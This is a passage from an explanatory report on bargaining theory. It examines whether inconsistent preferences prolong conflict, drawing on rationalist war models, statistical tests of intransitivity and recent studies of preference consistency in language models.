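# Whether inconsistent preferences inside an actor cause lasting conflict with others

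## What the claim says, and why consistent actors also fight

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and political science, studies how parties divide something they both want and why they sometimes fight over it instead. It usually assumes that actors have consistent preferences, meaning that they can rank all the outcomes, the ranking has a top, and it stays the same from one day to the next. Many real actors do not have consistent preferences. A plaintiff decides to settle, then changes her mind on the morning of the hearing without having learned anything new. A coalition government rejects every treaty on offer because each member party would accept a different one. People on the other side of such disputes tend to blame the inconsistency for how long the disputes last, on the grounds that nobody can make peace with an opponent who does not know what it wants.

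That complaint can mean four different things.

1. Inconsistency is necessary for lasting conflict: disputes drag on only where at least one actor has inconsistent preferences.
2. It is sufficient: an actor with inconsistent preferences will end up in lasting conflict.
3. It makes conflict likelier, without settling the matter either way.
4. It changes only the division: the parties reach a deal regardless, and inconsistency affects who gets how much.

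A single long war between consistent actors would refute the claim that inconsistent preferences are necessary for lasting conflict. The claim that they are sufficient fails if even one inconsistent actor settles its disputes. It is harder to judge whether inconsistency makes lasting conflict more likely, because that takes either a model or a comparison across many disputes. Inconsistency might also change only how the parties divide what is in dispute. This possibility matters in practice because a party that only gets poor terms needs a better negotiator, and a mediator can do little for it.

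### Preferences within an actor and between actors

In this report, an actor is anything that bargains as one party, whether a person, a group, a state or an AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", where the agent may be an individual or a collective. Economists commonly require preferences to be complete, transitive and consistent over time.

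An actor's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the actor either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The encyclopedia's example of incomplete preferences is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She is not indifferent, because adding a small bonus to one option would not settle her choice.

Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. An actor with cyclic preferences violates this by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so no option is best. For example, a ministry might prefer a lease to a sale, a sale to joint control, and joint control to a lease. Even an intelligent actor can have such preferences if a different feature of the options decides each comparison.

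Cheung (2024) describes time consistency as having preferences that do not change merely because time passes. An actor with time-inconsistent preferences ranks the same dated outcomes differently as the dates approach, even with no new information. For example, in March she chooses $110 on 2 May over $100 on 1 May, but on 1 May she takes the $100. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) documented reversals between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones in a series of experiments. An actor can be impatient and still consistent if she chooses the smaller, sooner reward no matter when she is asked.

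Preference inconsistency is the general term for all of these. It differs from disagreement between actors. Two heirs who both want the family house have a conflict of interest, though each may have consistent preferences. Finding out whether a real actor has inconsistent preferences takes some care, as the next section explains.

In groups, it can be hard to tell inconsistency inside an actor from disagreement between actors. A faction is a part of a group with consistent preferences of its own, and two factions that want different things can make the group look inconsistent from outside. A sub-agent plays the same role in a model of a single mind or AI system. Whether a conflict counts as internal depends on who is bargaining with whom. Two parties negotiating a coalition agreement are separate actors who disagree, but once they govern together and face a foreign state, the same disagreement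 is inside one actor.

### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 whatever the outcome. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, so it will accept any share of at least 0.5. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will concede up to 0.7. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore leaves both better off than a fight would. These divisions form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that every party prefers to continued conflict.

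Fearon (1995) proved the general result in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If A wins with probability p, and a fight costs A an amount a and B an amount b, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the fight, regardless of p. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. A gets a better deal because it is stronger, but the added strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight. Fearon was arguing against a common view among scholars of war that rational states fight when there is no peaceful bargain both would prefer.

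The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side likes gambling with the stakes. The parties can divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall within the range.

The range also makes the four claims more precise. A factor that moves both ends in the same direction changes only the division. A factor causes a fight only if it closes the range, hides it from the parties, or stops them from agreeing on a point inside it and keeping to it. From here on, a persistent conflict means a damaging dispute that continues although some available settlement would be better for every actor. A settlement is available if the parties could carry it out provided each kept to its terms, whether or not anyone trusts them to do so.

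### How consistent actors miss a deal

Fearon defended two explanations of why consistent actors fail to reach a settlement within the range, private information and commitment problems, and discussed a third, indivisible prizes, which he found less compelling. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's series on conflict between advanced AI systems, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), gives a fuller list. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities.) Clifton's instalment, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, keeps Fearon's explanations and adds miscoordination and preferences under which conflict is not costly.

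Private information is what one party knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose B knows everything in the example except whether a fight would cost A 0.1 or 0.3. If B offers A a share of 0.5, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.5. If B offers only 0.3, A accepts if its cost is 0.3, and B keeps 0.7. But if A's cost is 0.1, A fights, and the fight is worth only 0.3 to B. The lower offer is better for B on average whenever B thinks the high cost is more likely than the low one, so a sensible B will sometimes make an offer that starts a war.

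A could announce that its cost is low, but B knows that A would say so even if its cost were high. Fearon stresses that ignorance alone would not cause the war, since the parties could talk, but the incentive to misrepresent makes talking useless. His historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had no good way to correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

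This mechanism fits short wars better than long ones. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years of fighting, both sides of an insurgency usually have an accurate idea of each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Many keep fighting anyway. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Wars between states are mostly shorter. The 78 that Powell counts from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average.

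Commitment problems explain long conflicts better. Both sides can see a good settlement, but it fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Suppose the prize in the example is renewed every year for ten years. Whoever wins a fight now takes it every year, and each side loses 0.1 a year because of the fight. Fighting now is worth 5 in total to A and 3 to B. Dividing the prize each year, with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, would give them totals of 6 and 4, so both should prefer it.

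Now suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year. From then on A can get 0.8 a year by fighting, and it will not honour a deal that gives it less. Under peace, B can get at most the whole prize this year and 0.2 in each of the nine years after, a total of 2.8. B does better by fighting at once, which gives it 3. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that peace creates. In the example, A's value for fighting rises from 5 to 7.2, a shift of 2.2, which exceeds the surplus of 10 − 8 = 2.

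A's preferences never change in this story. It wants as much of the prize as it can get in both the first year and the tenth, and only its power has grown. But to B, a promise that A will break because its power has grown looks much like one that A will break because its preferences have changed.

A large advantage to striking first has a similar effect. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks and 0.45 when B attacks, A needs a share of at least 0.65 not to attack, but B will concede at most 0.55.

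The case for treating indivisible prizes as a separate cause is weak. Fearon grants that a throne may be hard to share, but replies that the parties can usually pay one another, trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. He remarks that before the Franco-Prussian War it doubtless occurred to no one that the two candidates for the Spanish throne might alternate, but domestic convention ruled this out, rather than anything about the throne itself. Powell goes further and argues that the underlying obstacle is a commitment problem. If A and B cannot split the prize, they can hold a lottery that gives it to A with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. However, the loser of the lottery may then refuse to hand the prize over. Clifton's appendix accordingly lists indivisibility only in combination with an inability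 to randomise.

Miscoordination can cause a fight even when neither side hides its strength or would break a promise. Suppose A vows to accept no less than 0.65 and B vows to concede no more than 0.55, each expecting the other to give way. Both figures lie inside the range, but no division satisfies both vows. Fearon thought that a small number of states facing only a coordination problem would resolve it by talking, and Powell also considers such explanations weak. Clifton replies that rational parties may not know each other's strategies and must sometimes commit themselves before learning what the other side has committed to. A better ability to make binding commitments does not remove this risk and can increase it.

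Lastly, an actor may not see conflict as a loss at all. Clifton's examples are pure spite, where an actor behaves as if it aimed to minimise the other's welfare, and unforgivingness, where an actor would rather punish forever than accept anything but its preferred terms. He considers these extremes unlikely. Milder versions matter more, since they narrow the bargaining range and leave the other mechanisms less room for error. If A's pleasure in B's losses offsets 0.08 of what A loses by fighting, the range starts at 0.58 instead of 0.5. Spiteful preferences like these can be complete, transitive and stable for decades.

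### What the list leaves open

None of these mechanisms requires an actor with inconsistent preferences, so conflict can occur without inconsistency. Lasting conflict can too, since Powell shows that Fearon's 2004 model of long civil wars depends on the same shifts of power as the example above. We therefore cannot infer from the length of a dispute alone whether the parties' preferences are inconsistent. Separating the possible causes in a real case takes further work, which a later section does for Brexit.

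One of these causes can be present without leading to a fight. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is close to explaining why a coin came up heads. Inconsistent preferences could still make war more likely, even though wars also happen without them.

It is hard to tell from the list how much room there is. Clifton calls it exhaustive apart from a few implausible edge cases, but only for actors that maximise expected utility. Such an actor assigns a number to each outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average, which it can do only if its preferences are complete and free of cycles. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that cyclic preferences violate expected utility theory. A time-inconsistent actor may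 maximise something at each moment, but it does not maximise any one thing over its whole life.

Fearon limited his subject in a similar way. He set irrational leaders aside on his first page and noted that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same model to a possible war between AI systems and humanity, and it also leaves out competition among interest groups within a side.

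So the standard theory shows that consistent actors can fight, but it does not address whether inconsistent ones fight more. There is some reason to suspect they might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how an actor can make a series of choices that each seem to serve its concerns but together serve them badly. A long dispute is a series of this kind, with a decision to fight on at every step.

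### When a dispute counts as wasteful

Persistent conflict, as defined above, requires a settlement that would be better for every actor. When an actor's preferences are inconsistent, it is unclear which of its rankings decides what is better for it. For example, a litigant wants in January to fight on until spring, but when spring comes she wishes she had settled in January, even though she has learned nothing new. Settling in January was better for her by her spring ranking but not by her January ranking.

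Factions raise the same difficulty, and Powell's model of it fits the running example with small changes. Let A be a state whose ruling faction takes three-quarters of what the state has while in office and a quarter when out of office. War would keep the faction in office, while a settlement leaves it with an even chance of losing office. The faction expects three-quarters of 0.5, or 0.375, from a war, and half of x from a settlement that gives the state a share x. It will therefore accept no less than 0.75 for the state, but B will concede only 0.7. A unitary A would have settled at 0.6.

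A settlement at 0.6 would be better than this war for the state as a whole. The opposition faction would expect 0.3 instead of 0.125, but the rulers would expect 0.3 instead of 0.375. If the opposition could promise the rulers 0.4 of the 0.6 and keep 0.2 for itself, both factions would gain from peace, and so would B. The promise fails because nobody can hold the opposition to it once it takes office.

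In the rest of this report, a dispute counts as wasteful only if some available settlement, including any payments among factions, would be better for every self or faction involved. The war in Powell's model is wasteful in this sense, because the settlement with the side payment exists and only trust is lacking. The litigant's case is wasteful only if there was a settlement she would have preferred to the lawsuit both in January and in spring.

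The strict standard excludes any war from which one faction gains more than the others could pay it to stop, such as a war that enriches a leader but harms soldiers and citizens. Fearon thought such wars very important in practice, though he did not analyse them. A looser standard would be worse here, because an analyst who can choose which self or faction counts can find waste in almost any dispute and then blame inconsistency for it.

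Gaps or cycles in an actor's rankings require further rules. If a self or faction cannot rank a settlement against continued conflict, the settlement does not count as better for that self or faction. If preferences run in a circle, only the direct comparison between the settlement and continued conflict counts.

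## Testing whether an actor's preferences are inconsistent

An actor's behaviour in a dispute is weak evidence that its preferences are inconsistent. A government that rejects a lease in spring and a sale in autumn may rank both below continuing to fight. Testing for inconsistency requires repeated choices between the same options, two at a time, while everything else stays the same, and the public record seldom contains these. An analyst can ask a negotiator or a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to make such choices. With a state, she may have to reconstruct them from votes, drafts and minutes, and her conclusion will be less certain.

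### Counting cycles

The simplest test is to offer the actor every pair from a set of options and count the cycles in its answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three options make three pairs, which an actor can answer in eight ways. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. An actor that chose by coin toss would therefore produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average, which is a benchmark for judging a reported rate.

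The failure rate expected from random choice depends on how triples are counted. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, score a triple only if the first two choices form a chain, A over B and B over C, and then check whether the third choice is A over C. An actor choosing at random fails this test half the time.

A count of cycles is also a poor measure of how inconsistent an actor is. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with options numbered from 0 to 101. An actor that always prefers the higher number, except that it prefers 0 to 2, has one cycle. If its only exception is that it prefers 0 to 101, it has 100 cycles. In both cases, reversing one choice would make the actor's preferences transitive. Finding no cycles is good evidence of transitive preferences, but when there are some, the number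 of choices the actor would have to reverse to remove them all is more informative.

### Comparing cycles with random error

Actors often choose differently when they face the same pair of options twice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes two ways this can happen without cyclic preferences. The actor may have one ranking and make errors, or have several rankings and switch between them from one judgement to the next. Each explanation rules out some patterns of choices.

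Suppose the ministry must repeatedly choose between a lease, a sale and joint control, two options at a time. It chooses the lease over the sale 70% of the time and the sale over joint control 80% of the time. If it has a single ranking and random error affects all the options alike, it should choose the lease over joint control at least 80% of the time. The difference in value between the lease and joint control is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either, and random error reverses a choice less often when the difference is larger.

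Let p(x, y) be the share of occasions on which the actor chooses x over y. The actor's choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if, whenever p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least one half, p(x, z) is at least as large as the larger of the two. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) compares this condition with a weak version, which requires only that p(x, z) be at least one half.

Suppose the ministry chooses the lease over joint control only 60% of the time. Its majority choices still form a ranking, so counting cycles would not reveal a problem. But 60% is 20 points below the minimum, and a single ranking with equal error cannot produce it. Several rankings could, for example if the legal department answers on some days and the finance department on others.

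Even if the ministry's preferences come from a mixture of rankings, they must stay within certain limits. Suppose it puts the sale above the lease 30% of the time and joint control above the sale 20% of the time. On all other occasions, which make up at least half of the total, it puts the lease above the sale and the sale above joint control, so it must put the lease above joint control. The general rule, known as the triangle inequality, is that p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) cannot exceed 1, where p(x, y) is the share of occasions on which the actor puts x above y. The ministry satisfies this rule if it puts the lease above joint control 60% of the time. If it did so only 40% of the time, either some of its preferences would be circular or its answers would depend on how the analyst asks.

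Strong stochastic transitivity can also fail because an actor is less sure of the value of some options than of others. The ministry may know exactly what the lease and the sale are worth but have only a vague idea of what joint control is worth. It will then choose reliably between lease and sale, but erratically when joint control is one of the options. This unequal error can violate the strong condition even if the ministry has a single ranking, but it cannot violate the weak condition.

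Small samples can also make consistent preferences look inconsistent. An actor that is indifferent among three options and picks at random will show a majority cycle in about a quarter of tests. Researchers can check for this by finding the single ranking that best fits the data, simulating many sets of choices from it, and counting how often those sets violate consistency as much as the real data do. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did this with 1,000 simulated sets for each case in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

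### Other causes of false cycles

The order in which options appear can create cycles by itself. An actor that always picks the first option will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the questions list them in that order. Some language models come close to this. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, when offered a choice between two work tasks, favoured the first position by odds of 257 to 1. Showing every pair in both orders equally often removes most of the problem.

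New information is harder to control for in a dispute that runs for years. A party may choose X over Y in January, Y over Z in June and Z over X in December because it learned something in the autumn. Asking it to choose between X and Y again in December would help, since a party whose ranking had changed should now answer differently.

Choices may also look inconsistent because the options differ in ways that nobody has stated. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who offers his adviser two meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. The student doubts her rationality until she explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and that she teaches in a different building on each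 of three days. Another student's adviser seems more consistent. She picks the alumni centre over the library and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time each, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. But the triangle inequality requires the last figure to be at least 80%, so changes in her location could not explain her choices.

In a real dispute, a lease offered before an election may not be the same option as a lease offered after it. But an analyst who can invent a new difference for every choice will never find a cycle in the actor's preferences. A hidden difference credibly explains an apparent cycle only if it also predicts choices the analyst has not yet seen.

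### Delayed rewards and two-way swaps

To test whether an actor's preferences are time-inconsistent, an analyst needs to ask about the same choice on at least two dates. For the choice described earlier, between $100 on 1 May and $110 on 2 May, the analyst would ask once in March and again on 1 May, and check that the actor had learned nothing relevant in between.

Researchers often take a shortcut by asking all their questions on one day. In March, for example, they might ask an actor to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between the same amounts a day apart in May. This method can make a consistent actor look inconsistent, or miss a real inconsistency. An actor with a bill due that week may take the $100 in March but plan to wait for the $110 in May, and then do so. Another may choose the $110 both times when asked in March, then take the $100 when May comes.

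In *Utility Engineering*, the starting point for most later work on language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. All delays were counted from the same date. They then estimated the future sum that each model treated as equal to $1,000 now. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbolic curve, on which each further month of delay removes a smaller share of the remaining value. This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

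Hyperbolic discounting leads to reversals only if the model measures delay from the current date each time it chooses. Suppose a reward delayed by n months keeps 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its value. Today, $1,000 in 24 months is worth $294 and $1,500 in 36 months is worth $326, so the model plans to wait for the larger sum. After 24 months, the $1,000 is available at once and the $1,500 is still a year away. If the model measures delay from this new date, the $1,500 is worth only $682, and it switches to the $1,000. If it still measures delay from the original date, it keeps to its plan. Mazeika and colleagues' data do not show which of these a model would do. An experimenter could find out by telling the model that 24 months have passed and nothing else has changed, then asking it to choose again.

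Testing for incomplete preferences requires a different design, because a forced choice hides them. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that someone who must pick one of two options cannot report indifference or the lack of a preference. The studies of language models have the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues took larger models' more decisive choices as a sign that their preferences were becoming more complete, but granted that those preferences might still be arranged at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) counted each unusable answer as half a vote for each option, so a refusal to choose was recorded as indifference.

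Offering an actor swaps in both directions can reveal a missing ranking that a forced choice would hide. The analyst gives the actor X and offers to exchange it for Y, and on another occasion gives it Y and offers X. An actor that refuses both swaps may have no ranking of the two, but it may also be indifferent and unwilling to take the trouble. The analyst can distinguish these cases by adding a bonus b to each swap. Suppose the actor values X at u and Y at v, and the trouble of swapping reduces the value of a swap to the actor by c. It will refuse to give up X only if u is at least v + b − c, and refuse to give up Y only if v is at least u + b − c. Adding the two conditions gives b ≤ c, so an actor with complete preferences must accept at least one swap once b exceeds c.

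This reasoning assumes that owning a thing does not raise its value to the owner. But people often become attached to what they have, and states often become attached to land they hold. The analyst should therefore also ask the actor to choose between the options when it holds neither.

### The dispute over cycles in people

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that some people have cyclic preferences. In his main experiment, eight students chose between pairs of gambles from a series of five. Each gamble in the series offered a slightly better chance of winning a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Each student saw all ten pairs 20 times, with unrelated choices in between to keep them from remembering their answers. A student who ignored small differences in the odds would choose in a cycle, taking the larger prize between neighbouring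 gambles but the better odds between gambles from opposite ends of the series.

Tversky assumed that a student preferred whichever gamble she chose more than half the time, and looked for violations of the weak condition. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that his conclusion stayed controversial because his analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders.

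Regenwetter and colleagues raised two objections. First, a person's majority choices can run in a circle even when each single choice came from a ranking, as with the adviser and her three buildings. Second, Iverson and Falmagne had reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found only one of his violations to be significant. Few researchers noticed the reanalysis. Regenwetter and colleagues counted fewer than 25 citations of it in 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky again, but it did not allow for each student switching between several rankings.

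Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to 107 data sets from other studies, many of which researchers had designed to produce cycles. Only 12 fell outside its limits, four of them by a statistically significant margin, which is about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the variation in choices to people ranking the options differently at different moments. The cycles are sometimes described as noise instead, but they consider it unsatisfying to assume that people make errors almost half the time.

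The 107 data sets pool the choices of many respondents, so they are weaker evidence about individuals than their number suggests. The method can also miss cyclic preferences. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half the days, and the reverse on the others, her choices for every pair will average 50%. This satisfies the triangle inequality, even though her answers on any given day form a cycle. As Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, the method assumes that people draw a ranking at random for each choice. Detecting such a person would require looking at complete sets of answers from single sessions.

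Later replications have not settled the matter. *Risky decision making* lists three attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications, fitted a model to each participant, and found that many participants violated the weak condition in predictable ways. Their result makes it hard to dismiss Tversky's pattern as an accident, but it does not resolve the objection that majority choices can be cyclic even when preferences are not.

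On this evidence, stable cycles in one person's preferences are possible but hard to demonstrate, even with 20 repetitions of every choice in a laboratory. Someone who infers from three rejected offers that an opponent's preferences are cyclical should first check for a false positive. A cycle may also matter less than it seems. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that, in research on people, inconsistencies are concentrated among options of nearly equal value, where an actor would lose little by settling on any of them.

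### Language models: fewer cycles, but structured ones

Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times. Mazeika and colleagues made 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented the pairs in both orders and fitted a score to each outcome. The share of outcome triples that formed cycles fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest ones, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

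These were stated preferences about hypothetical outcomes. Wang and colleagues instead required models to carry out the task they picked. They tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom of a standard capability index to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions and chose which question in each pair to answer. Of the 200 questions used, 180 came from Quora and 20 were synthetic. Cycles again became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67.

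Part of this trend comes from order bias, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices. When they left out the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened to −0.60, with 14 models remaining. For a second set of choices, between work tasks from 44 occupations, it weakened to −0.25, which is not distinguishable from zero. They regard the full sample as more representative, because a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. In a dispute the cause matters, because a mediator can correct for order bias by presenting each pair of proposals in both orders, but cannot remove a genuine cycle this way.

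Even when cycles are rare, they may not be random. Chawla and colleagues tested this on seven smaller models with public weights. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings. For each triple, Chawla and colleagues computed the shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, which is 0.8 − 0.6, or 20 percentage points, in the ministry example above. They then compared the average shortfall over all triples with what a single ranking plus equal error would produce.

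The shortfall was larger than expected for every model and every task, even with the wording and order held fixed. The typical excess over the expected shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to about 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Unequal error could explain some of the smaller violations, but not a reversal like this.

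Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings, each with its own weight, and used it to predict choices between held-out pairs. It predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

The evidence for several rankings is good but incomplete. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit used only one ranking, yet the excess violations remained. For example, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking on the car dilemmas and an excess of about 3 points. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain the excess in these cases. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

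The questions about cities show that a test of preferences can pick up mistaken beliefs, since these questions have a correct answer and the choices express no preference. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated the strong condition, compared with 5.7% on average. A negotiating party could appear to have cyclic preferences for the same reason if its estimates of a territory's value depend on which adviser it last consulted.

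### How one ranking can fit well and still miss a pattern

A single ranking of outcomes nevertheless predicts most choices. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models on four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting policies. They fitted scores to the choices in 95% of the pairs and used those scores to predict the choices in the other 5%. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and kind of outcome.

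Zhou and Ackerman used different models and questions from Chawla and colleagues, so the results need not conflict. Both results could also hold for a single data set, because accuracy measures only whether a ranking predicts which option is chosen more often. The ranking "lease, sale, joint control" correctly predicts all three of the ministry's majority choices, so its accuracy is 100%, even though the ministry chooses the lease over joint control far less often than that ranking implies.

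Errors about one option also affect few pairs. Fifty cities make 1,225 pairs, and only 49 include Denver, so a ranking that got every comparison with Denver wrong and all the others right would still be 96% accurate. Many other pairs are easy to rank. For example, Zhou and Ackerman's lists include both saving 1,000 people of a given religion and saving one. When outcomes differed only in the number of people saved, the fitted scores almost always rose with that number.

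A departure from a ranking is systematic if it recurs in the same direction for the same options. Zhou and Ackerman set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so sampling noise can explain little of the remaining 5.6%. The misses must come mostly from order effects, imprecise scores or real departures from the ranking. Overall accuracy may matter little to a negotiator, because talks usually narrow to a few options that the other side values about equally, and a single ranking is most likely to get those comparisons wrong.

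### Numerical judgements and incentives

Negotiators need to know how much each option is worth as well as how the options rank, and people increasingly use language models to estimate this. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another. If both rooms cost $180, it should also estimate that the better room's price could rise by $60 before the traveller became indifferent between them. Ford and colleagues tested whether models' answers were consistent in this way for flights, apartments and hotels. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of what a person wanted, and asked 300 questions 15 times each.

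For each of nine groups of questions, the researchers looked for the set of dollar values that came closest to reproducing a model's average answers. For five of the models, no set of values could reproduce the answers in any group to within random variation. The same was true of Qwen 3.6 27B in four groups. The typical remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, with only three rooms at three prices, so the larger errors may not be due to hotels themselves.

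The models were most inconsistent between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the difference between two separate valuations conflicted with the direct comparison in 42% to 88% of cases. In 2% to 12.5% of cases, the two methods favoured opposite offers. A model could rank every flight transitively, with no cycles, and still give dollar amounts that do not add up. The lowest offer an agent would accept may therefore depend on how its owner phrased the question. A later section considers whether this affects negotiations between AI agents. The test assumes that an extra dollar always has the same value to the traveller. Ford and colleagues did not put the questions to people, who also give inconsistent valuations.

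Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a consistent ranking motivates a model. They had the seven models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of other models compared the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do its best raised the figure to 76.8%, so the panel could detect extra effort.

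The sponsor was fictional, and the models may have treated the promise as fictional too. Wang and colleagues' models did act on their choices, but only by doing the task they had just picked. Neither experiment shows that a model will give something up to get an outcome it ranks highly, and a bargaining concession relies on that. A mediator hoping to win over an AI system with such a concession would first have to check that offering it changes what the system does.

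## Bargainers whose patience changes with time

Delay hurts the parties in most disputes, so the terms a party accepts depend on how much it minds waiting. Someone whose patience changes as a date approaches may refuse an offer today because she plans to hold out for a better one, then abandon the plan tomorrow. Such a bargainer seems likely to prolong a dispute. The economist Sebastian Kodritsch, who now publishes as Schweighofer-Kodritsch, found that whether this can happen depends on which periods of delay the bargainer minds most.

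### The alternating-offers game

Kodritsch started from a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982. Two parties, A and B, bargain over a prize worth 1. A proposes a division, and if B accepts, they carry it out at once and the game ends, so the game doesn't cover settlements that a later self would break. If B refuses, one period passes and B makes a proposal. They keep taking turns, with no deadline. Each party knows the other's preferences and cares only about its own share and when it arrives, so disagreement hurts them only by delaying the division.

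A party's discount factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one period later. Suppose A's discount factor is always r and B's is always s. Let x be the share that A keeps when A proposes, and y the share that B keeps when B proposes. By refusing A's offer, B can get y one period later, which is worth s × y now. A therefore offers B exactly that much, so x = 1 − sy. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − rx. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

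x = (1 − s) / (1 − rs).

If both discount factors are 0.9, A keeps 0.1/0.19, or 0.526, and B gets 0.474. If B's is 0.5 and A's is still 0.9, A keeps 0.5/0.55, or 0.909. The more patient party gets more because it loses less when an offer is refused.

These equations assume that each party makes the same proposal every time its turn comes. Shaked and Sutton showed in 1984 that, with constant discount factors, no other outcome is possible in equilibrium. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies from which neither party would gain by departing at any stage. Let M be the most that A can get in any equilibrium when it proposes. A will then accept rM whenever B proposes, so B can get at least 1 − rM on its own turn. A must therefore offer B at least s(1 − rM), which gives M = 1 − s(1 − rM). The least that A can get satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution, so the most and the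 least are equal. The resulting shares add up to the whole prize, so none of it is lost through delay.

### Why present bias does not cause delay

The function d(t) gives the share of a reward's value that remains after a delay of t periods. The ratio P(t) = d(t+1)/d(t) is the share of that remaining value that survives one more period. If P(t) is the same for every t, the discount factor is constant and the party's preferences are consistent over time. If P(t) varies with t and the party always measures delay from the current date, its preferences are time-inconsistent.

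A party has present bias if it discounts a period of delay at least as heavily when the delay starts now as when it starts later, so that P(0) is no larger than any later P(t). Constant discounting meets this condition with equality. Economists often model a stronger bias by assuming that a party discounts the first period of delay more heavily than later ones, which it discounts equally. For example, a reward might keep 0.63 of its value over the first period and 0.9 over each later period.

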